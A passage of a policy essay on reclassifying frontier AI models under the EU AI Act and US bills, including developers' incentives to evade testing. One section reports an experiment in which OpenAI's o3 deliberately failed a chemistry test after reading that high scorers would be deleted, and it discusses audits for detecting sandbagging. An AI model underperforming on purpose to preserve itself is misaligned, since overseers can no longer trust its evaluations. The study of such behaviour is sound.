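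The EU already has part of this in Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But these powers are for proven or well-supported concerns. The Act contains nothing comparable to the light duties above that would apply in the weeks between an alert and a decision.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released its draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act, which first appeared in July. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

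| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Condition for release | Model meets government safety standards | Developer obtains approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to halt | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency orders | Government can withhold approval or block a dangerous model | Government can block a dangerous model |
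| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, partly because it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. They describe MONITOR as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

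#### Coverage and changes after release

The July version of FRONTIER is the most explicit about coverage. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run "and any subsequent substantial modification", much as California's law does. Kestrel is at about a tenth of that threshold, so the definition would not cover it, whatever anyone built around it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill would also impose requirements that vary with the developer's size.

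Another provision of the July bill also bears on scaffolding. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. If an attacker uses a model to write a polite email and an ordinary hacking program to do the rest, the developer should not be held responsible for the break-in. When a scaffold lets the model itself find and exploit a security flaw, the model clearly contributes. Many cases will fall between these two, and evaluators and courts would have to decide whether the model's contribution was material.

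SAFE would have evaluators test models before internal or external deployment. Testing before internal deployment is valuable because a model can escape or do damage before its release. How SAFE would handle later changes depends on whether an update counts as a new deployment. If every update counts, the government's evaluators face the workload that made testing every version of Heron impractical, but if only a new model counts, a developer can add capabilities for years after a single test. MONITOR has the same problem with licences. A licence for Kestrel could cover only the January version, every later version, or every version that stays within agreed limits. The last option would work much like the FDA's plans for medical devices.

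Tests before deployment are poorly suited to scaffolds built by outsiders, because the developer deploys nothing when someone else publishes a scaffold. Only a power to act against a model already in use can address these scaffolds.

#### The power to halt and the right to appeal

A power to halt a model can be too broad, as the Fable 5 directive shows, or too narrow. Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power than the directive's in a draft bill, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators who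 found such a risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

If Anthropic describes the Amazon report accurately, the government could not have recalled Fable 5 under this standard, which is presumably part of the standard's appeal to the company. The numbers are useful because a court could review them, and a regulator could still act against a closed model when the danger became imminent. Requiring imminent danger works poorly for open weights, however, because thousands of people may hold copies by the time an attack is imminent. A regulator can block an open-weight model effectively only before anyone knows who will misuse it.

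SAFE's emergency power would take effect almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of its other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. During the delay, the Commerce Secretary could also halt a model before the government had set the safety standards that would normally apply. An emergency order issued then could resemble the Fable 5 directive, with a clearer legal basis but no settled test for ending it.

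That makes the right to appeal especially important. SAFE's sponsors promise "due process" in announcing the bill's outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). To make that promise meaningful, a statute would have to specify what evidence the developer sees, who reviews the order and how soon, and whether the model stays offline during the review. A model that may enable a biological attack should stay offline, but then the review must finish within days. Rivals release new models every few months, so a model cleared after a year would have lost most of its commercial value.

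A court would also struggle to decide quickly whether a jailbreak matters. A small panel of technical reviewers with security clearances could test the disputed finding within a week, and a judge could later examine whether the agency had followed the law. No one who reviews the order should come from the team that issued it. FSOC is a poor example because it hears objections to its own proposals.

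### Leaving the class as the frontier moves on

Article 52 allows reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated under paragraph 4. It provides no express way to remove a model that was classified because of its compute once the initial rebuttal has failed. The model's compute total can only rise, so it could remain in the class long after much better models have appeared. The Commission could remove such models from the class together by raising the threshold. If it chose 10^26, the presumption would no longer apply to the updated Kestrel or to any other model between the old and new thresholds.

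Whether to lift a model's classification depends on why the model was classified. Duties meant for the newest and least understood models can end when stronger models arrive, but duties tied to a particular danger should end only when that danger has shrunk, for example because software makers have fixed the flaws that the model can exploit.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the European Commission designates a platform as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Platforms must publish their average user numbers at least every six months. If a platform stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year, the Commission must end the designation. In 2025, it ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site, on this ground.

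The rule improves on Article 52 of the AI Act because the Commission has to act, whereas under Article 52 it "may" reassess, and because the platform does not have to argue that its business has changed. Requiring a full year also prevents a platform whose reports alternate between 44 and 46 million users from moving in and out of the class every six months.

A similar rule could work for AI if the regulator chose the right measure. Unlike user numbers, the capability of a fixed model file doesn't fall, though its position relative to other models does. Suppose the regulator treats a model as one of the most advanced if its score on a hacking test is at least 80% of the best model's score, and separately treats any score above 25% as dangerous.

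| Date | Best model's score | Line for the most advanced | Kestrel with the scaffold | Among the most advanced? | Above the danger line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 45% | 36% | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| March 2028 | 55% | 44% | 40% | No | Yes |
| September 2028 | 70% | 56% | 40% | No | Yes |
| March 2029 | 80% | 64% | 40% | No | Yes |

By March 2029 Kestrel has been below the first line for a year, so the duties meant for the most advanced models no longer apply to it, but those that concern hacking still do. If a better scaffold published in the summer of 2028 had raised Kestrel's score to 60%, the September test would have put it back among the most advanced models and the year would have started again. The regulator therefore has to retest Kestrel with current tools instead of just comparing its old score with new models' results.

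Repeated tests also make it less likely that a model falls below a threshold by luck. If a single test has a 10% chance of wrongly placing a model below the threshold, two independent tests have a 1% chance of both doing so. The errors will rarely be fully independent, because the same testers may overlook the same skill twice, so a different team should run at least one of the tests.

#### When rival models are the reason for release

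Developers will often argue that a classification is pointless because other models can do the same thing, as Anthropic did about Fable 5. This argument can be valid. If anyone can download a weaker model that already performs a task, restricting a stronger model only because it can perform that task protects nobody.

But the argument can become circular. Suppose Kestrel and a rival model can both break into hospital networks, and both belong to the stricter class. Kestrel's developer asks the regulator to remove it from the class because the rival is available, and the rival's developer makes the same request because Kestrel is available. Both developers are right about availability, but if the regulator accepts both requests, two dangerous models leave the class although nothing has become safer.

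The July version of FRONTIER contained a useful safeguard against this. It excluded risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, but only if the information comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a recipe in a library book, but not the same recipe from a rival's chatbot. This rule may go too far if applied to removal, because regulating one developer cannot make another's widely available open weights scarce again. A regulator could instead accept comparisons only with models it can no longer restrict.

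#### Released weights

A closed model can leave the class if its developer withdraws it. If Kestrel's developer takes the model off the market and nobody else has the weights, users can no longer reach it, and the developer could be relieved of most of its duties while continuing to secure the weights. The classification should return if the developer puts the model back into service.

The developer of an open-weight model such as Wren cannot end the classification this way, because copies would remain on other people's computers. Keeping the classification would not restore control over those copies, but it can still require the developer to test new methods of misuse, warn likely victims and report incidents. These duties remain worthwhile as long as people use the model and the tests produce new information.

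The regulator could eventually end the duties that apply to Wren if a year of testing found nothing new and far stronger models had replaced it in ordinary use. It should then record that the duties ended because they no longer help, and that Wren can still do everything it could before. Otherwise a later developer might cite this decision as proof that a similar model is safe to release.

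## How reclassification rules change what developers do

Once developers know how a reclassification rule would affect them, they will plan with it in mind. Kestrel's developer might do what the regulator wants and drop a feature that would push Kestrel's hacking score above 25%. It might instead move the feature to another company, or test so lightly that the score stays low, which would leave the danger unchanged and the regulator knowing less about it.

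### Staying outside the class

A developer that expects its next model to need 1.2 × 10^25 operations can stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 and avoid the EU's presumption of systemic risk. Banks have similarly kept their assets just below regulatory thresholds. The evidence so far shows that AI developers can limit training compute in this way, but not that they have done so to avoid the presumption.

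*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates how much training compute several techniques save. In model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it instead of starting again, which saves 20% to 76%. A model that would take 2 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch might take as few as 4.8 × 10^24. Developers can also usually train with about 100 times less compute if they use 100 to 1,000 times more than the efficient amount for each answer. These estimates come from experiments done for other purposes. The techniques also save money, so developers have a reason to use them apart from the rules.

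Developers in the United States have a harder time aiming just below a capability score because the White House had still not published its testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A company may also split itself to stay under a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule sets the threshold at $1 billion in spending, so a laboratory with a $1.6 billion budget could become two companies that spend $800 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection and reply that other fields of law already deal with it. For example, banking regulators ask whether companies are under common control, and courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier. Their analogy to other fields of law works better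 for sister companies than for independent ones. If one firm supplies a model, another the scaffold and a third the servers, each may have a good commercial reason for its role, but nobody has tested the combination.

Even without a partner, a developer can release a plain model and leave customers to write the scaffold. The scaffold doesn't count towards the EU's or California's compute threshold. Experiments such as Lewis's show that a better scaffold can matter, but they don't show that any developer has held one back to avoid regulation.

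The American review may encourage developers to publish their models' weights, which they can never take back. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to open-weight models. If so, a developer could avoid the review by publishing. The incentive is weak while the review is voluntary, but it would be much stronger if Congress made the review compulsory and kept the exemption.

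Many duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market, so the simplest way to avoid them may be to keep the model in-house and use it, for example, to trade shares or design the next model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers such use. The Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and a laboratory might argue that designing its next model qualifies. California's SB 53 is clearer, because it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models.

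Developers commonly use models internally before release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic made substantial use of versions of Claude Opus 4.7 before deployment. Any company would want to try out a model before selling it, so these examples are not evidence that developers are avoiding the rules.

### Avoiding the evidence

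A developer that never tests a model will not find that it has crossed a regulatory threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by a model's dangerous properties would create "quite perverse incentives" for developers not to investigate or disclose those properties.

Economists have studied the same problem in consumer products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that decide whether to pay to find out how dangerous their products are. More firms investigate if they may withhold bad results than if they must publish whatever they find, because publishing a bad result would reduce their sales. Customers also hear good news more often when firms may withhold bad results. Either rule can be better for society.

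An earlier model in Shavell (1994), *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, supports the firmer conclusion that sellers should be made to disclose, because the freedom to keep silent leads people to spend too much on information. Both models are only an analogy for AI, because they concern customers deciding what to buy. The victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the product and cannot protect themselves by refusing it.

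A weak test is harder to spot than a missing one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, criticises publishing results only for models with safeguards in place. Those results make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. This is direct evidence that AI developers publish flattering test results, but it does not prove that they do so to avoid regulation.

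A model can also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might train it to do so, or it might do so without instruction. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test. A hidden note said that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted answers that earned a failing score. So a model can connect its score with a consequence, at least when the experimenters supply one, though deletion threatens a model much more directly than extra paperwork for its developer does.

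*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists signs of sandbagging, including uneven scores on equally hard tasks and lower scores in tests than in real work. These signs may be difficult to use. In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one team trained some models to underperform and another tried to identify them with ten methods. Methods that relied only on the models' outputs largely failed. Methods that examined a model's internals or trained it further were more promising, but they need deeper access than outside testers often have. The institute cautions that the models it trained may not resemble real cases of sandbagging.

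### Wanting the label

Some developers may prefer to be in the stricter class because it signals to customers that a model is powerful. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model while defenders fixed the flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A rival's remark is poor evidence of Anthropic's motive, but it does show how easily a competitor can interpret a warning as an advertisement.

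If Kestrel's classification brought its developer $15 million in extra sales, duties that cost $20 million would leave the developer only $5 million worse off, so it would have much less reason to avoid a test. But developers might exaggerate dangers to get the label, and officials would then spend time on models that don't need their attention. A secret designation would do little to increase sales.

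None of these behaviours leaves a unique trace, so a regulator has to consider innocent explanations as well.

| Behaviour | Possible sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping below a threshold | Unusually many models just under it and few just over | Budget or hardware limits |
| Splitting a company or product | Separate firms share owners, staff or chips | Ordinary specialisation |
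| Leaving scaffolds to customers | Developer's own staff use a much better scaffold than its testers do | Customers prefer to build their own |
| Keeping a model internal | Long delay before release despite heavy internal use | Safety testing |
| Testing weakly | Independent testers get much higher scores | Testing methods have improved |
| Underperforming on purpose | Model does worse in tests than in real work | Faulty test set-up |
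| Seeking the label | Developer advertises the classification of an unremarkable model | Genuine caution |

### The decision to test

Suppose an outsider publishes a new scaffold and Kestrel's developer must decide whether to test the model with it. Let *p* be the chance that the test shows a crossing into the stricter class, *K* the cost of designation over the next year, and *v* what the developer gains from knowing the result, minus the cost of the test. If the developer does not test, *q* is the chance that the authorities find out about a crossing, and *F* is the fine they would then impose.

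A developer that tests can expect *v* − *pK*. One that doesn't can expect −*pq*(*K* + *F*), because if the authorities find a crossing, it pays the fine and bears the cost of designation as well. Testing therefore pays if

*v* > *pK* − *pq*(*K* + *F*).

With *K* = $20 million and *p* = 0.3, testing has an expected designation cost of $6 million. If the fine is $100 million and *q* is 0.2, not testing has an expected cost of $7.2 million, so testing pays even if *v* is zero. If *q* is only 0.1, not testing costs $3.6 million, and the developer will test only if *v* is above $2.4 million. For other combinations, the table gives the lowest *v* at which testing pays. A negative figure means the developer would test even at a net loss of up to that amount.

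| Chance of discovery (*q*) | Fine of $50 million | Fine of $100 million | Fine of $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $4.95 million | $4.2 million | $2.7 million |
| 0.1 | $3.9 million | $2.4 million | −$0.6 million |
| 0.2 | $1.8 million | −$1.2 million | −$7.2 million |

If *v* is zero, *p* doesn't affect the decision, and testing pays whenever *q* exceeds *K*/(*K* + *F*), which is one in six with a $100 million fine. Below that threshold, the developers most likely to find a crossing are the least willing to test, because a higher *p* makes testing less attractive. At *q* = 0.1, a developer that puts the chance of a crossing at 60% needs a *v* of $4.8 million for testing to pay, twice as much as one that puts it at 30%.

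A small company may have little to fear from a fine based only on turnover. At 3%, a company with $3.3 billion in sales would pay about $100 million, but a start-up with $10 million in sales would pay $300,000. If designation cost the start-up $2 million, the chance of discovery would have to be about 87% before the fine alone would lead it to test.

The model assumes that developers care only about expected profit, that tests are always right, and that designation costs the same however it comes about. It also assumes that an undiscovered crossing costs the developer nothing, although victims might sue. Nobody has measured *q* for AI, so the figures are illustrative.

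The most doubtful assumption is that a developer reports what it finds. Once the developer knows that Kestrel has crossed the threshold, reporting costs $20 million, while silence has an expected cost of $12 million if the chance of discovery, *q*, is 0.1 and the fine is $100 million. The developer would therefore do better to test privately and say nothing. To prevent that, the fine for hiding a known crossing would have to exceed $180 million, or the chance of discovery would have to rise, for instance because employees who had seen the result could report it.

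### Making a report cheaper than silence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) shows that people will report their own violations if the certain penalty for reporting is no higher than the expected penalty for staying silent. If the two penalties are equal, people report, and breaking the rule becomes no more attractive. The authorities also save money because they don't have to investigate those who report. For example, investigating one in five of 100 developers at $200,000 each would cost $4 million. If 30 developers reported crossing a threshold, investigating one in five of the other 70 would cost $2.8 million. The model covers harmful acts in general, with pollution as a typical example, so applying it to AI is another analogy.

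Applied to Kestrel, it suggests that protection from fines is necessary but may not be enough to make the developer report a problem. Suppose the developer skips a test in spring, runs it in autumn and discovers that the model has been over the threshold for months. With the full fine, reporting this costs $120 million and staying silent costs $12 million. If the regulator waives the fine, reporting still costs $20 million. The developer will report only if the regulator also reduces that cost by more than $8 million or raises the chance of discovery above one in six.

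Developers may postpone tests if they know they can report themselves later without being fined. The regulator could limit this by protecting only those that report within, say, ten days of a result and before officials have started asking questions. It should not protect them from claims by people the model has harmed.

Rewards for reporting can also speed up rivals' research. In Ding's theoretical model, a laboratory that publishes a warning prompts defenders to fix the danger, but a competitor may infer that it is falling behind and accelerate. The most advanced laboratories lose the most from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Over part of the model's range, doubling the reward for a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so total acceleration quadruples.

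According to Ding, a laboratory's voluntary warnings reduce the risk of a shared accident overall if lowering that risk is its only reward. An outside reward can remove this guarantee by encouraging warnings that speed up rivals more than they help defenders. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings reduces how much each public warning speeds up rivals, which is a good reason to let developers report a crossing to the regulator first. The drawback is that customers and potential victims learn about the danger later.

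A regulator could instead make testing more valuable to developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they opt in to certification by private bodies and meet a higher standard of care. If that protection required the test and were worth $3 million more to Kestrel's developer than the cost of certification, *v* would exceed the $2.4 million needed at *q* = 0.1. Victims would bear the cost, since they would lose a claim against the company most able to pay. Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* notes that participation in the American review is voluntary but also comes with incentives.

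### Smaller steps and more time

Graduated duties increase in stages as a model becomes more dangerous. If the first stage costs Kestrel's developer $5 million instead of $20 million, the chance of discovery needed to make testing worthwhile at *v* = 0 falls from about 17% to 5%. The developer also has less reason to stop below the line. A feature that would earn $8 million is worth adding if it brings $5 million of duties, but not if it brings $20 million.

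If duties increase in small steps, the regulator must define and measure several thresholds, and developers can dispute each one. Small steps also give more developers a reason to stay below a threshold, as narrower bands do for banks. Light early duties would be inadequate for a model that jumps straight to the highest level of danger, so the regulator must be able to skip stages.

Giving developers time to comply has a similar effect. If a developer that reports a crossing gets six months before the full duties begin, its first-year cost falls to about $10 million. A developer that doesn't report gets no delay, and at *q* = 0.1 its expected cost is still $12 million, so reporting becomes cheaper.

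Postponing a useful duty can cost the public more than it saves the developer. If the postponed measures would prevent $1 million of harm a week, a six-month delay that saves the developer $10 million costs the public $26 million. The regulator should therefore give the developer time to hire auditors or reorganise a safety team, but require it to secure the weights and repair a failed safeguard immediately.

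### Independent testing

Polinsky and Shavell observe that mandatory disclosure would not discourage investigation if the government could perfectly control how firms investigate. In practice, the government controls only part of the investigation. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Likewise, a rule that requires a hacking test with 2.5 million tokens does not make developers find out what a model can do with 50 million.

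Independent testers have less reason than the developer to stop testing early, and they increase the chance that a crossing is discovered. Suppose 50 models exceed a compute threshold that makes them eligible for testing. The regulator tests 17 of them at random, at $200,000 each, for a total of $3.4 million, and its tests detect half of the crossings among the models tested. The chance that it discovers any particular crossing is then 17%, just enough to make testing worthwhile for a developer in the main example even if *v* is zero. If the tests detected only a quarter of those crossings, the regulator would have to test twice as many models for the same chance of discovery.

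Besides money, outside testers need access to valuable secrets, and too few people are qualified to do the work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, argues that the state needs a stronger evaluation system to check what companies disclose.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to host independent reviewers inside their companies if the public learns nothing about the review, or only that it took place. A detailed public report would give outsiders more to check but might reveal vulnerabilities or trade secrets. As a compromise, developers could have a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the reviewers kept control of the report. The regulator would need the full results to classify the model, even if the public got only a summary.

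Researchers who test models without an invitation also need protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends shielding good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they follow disclosed rules and handle sensitive findings responsibly. It rejects blanket immunity, which an attacker could exploit by claiming to be a researcher. But an honest tester may not learn whether the protection applies until after testing.

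### Rules against evasion

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* recommends that regulators adjust their compute counts for savings, allowing for a saving of up to about tenfold when a model reuses what an earlier one learned. A distilled model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations could then count as 4 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. The paper also recommends that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because general performance improves measurably at around that level.

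Such adjustments would catch some harmless models because they assume the maximum tenfold saving, and the typical saving is smaller. Small companies would suffer most because they often rely on distillation to compete. A developer should be able to rebut the adjusted figure with a thorough capability test, though this adds $200,000 to the cost of a model that may have been cheap to train.

If a company splits up, a rule could add together the spending of all firms under common control. This would be easy to apply to sister companies and would not require proof of bad intent. Independent firms that cooperate on a product are harder to deal with. If the regulator must prove that they intended to evade the law, a case could take years. If the regulator looks only at their combined product, an ordinary supplier may acquire duties because of what its customers do. Testing the finished product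 and making its operator responsible would avoid both problems, if the regulator can find the operator.

### Reviews that delay repairs

A regulator could try to close these gaps by reviewing every update, but Ball notes that developers already change their models almost weekly. If a broken safeguard led to $500,000 of harm a week, a four-week wait for a review of its repair would allow $2 million of harm, ten times the price of the test. Developers might also combine repairs into a few large releases to reduce the number of reviews, leaving users exposed for longer.

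Exempting safety repairs removes the delay but gives developers a reason to describe ordinary improvements as repairs. The regulator could run a short capability test after each exempt release and withdraw the exemption from any developer that misused it. An occasional dangerous update would still reach users before anyone noticed, but that seems better than delaying every repair.

### When avoidance is the aim

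Supporters of strict rules can fairly reply that the rules are meant to deter some capabilities. If Kestrel's developer removes hacking exercises from its training data to stay out of the stricter class, and Kestrel becomes worse at hacking hospitals, the rule has worked. GE Capital likewise became smaller and safer before FSOC released it, whatever its motives.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, deterrence is worthwhile when an act does more harm than it benefits the person who commits it, after allowing for the cost of enforcement. Suppose a new feature would earn Kestrel's developer $15 million but cause $40 million of expected harm to others. If releasing it triggered duties costing $20 million, the developer would drop it, and society would be $25 million better off. If the expected harm were only $2 million, the developer would still drop the feature, and society would lose a net benefit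 of $13 million. The second case is a real possibility with hacking skills, because defenders also use them to find and repair flaws.

To find out whether a developer has made a model less dangerous or only avoided designation, a regulator can test the model again without safeguards, using the best available scaffold and a large token budget. If the model still cannot break into the practice servers, the developer has probably reduced the danger. But if a customer can restore the skill in an afternoon, the developer has lowered the test score without making the model much safer. Stopping a training run early can reduce the danger, because it may produce a weaker model. Splitting a company or testing badly does not change the model. Keeping a model internal does some good, because fewer people can misuse it, but the model may still escape or attack outside systems, and the regulator may not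 know that it exists.
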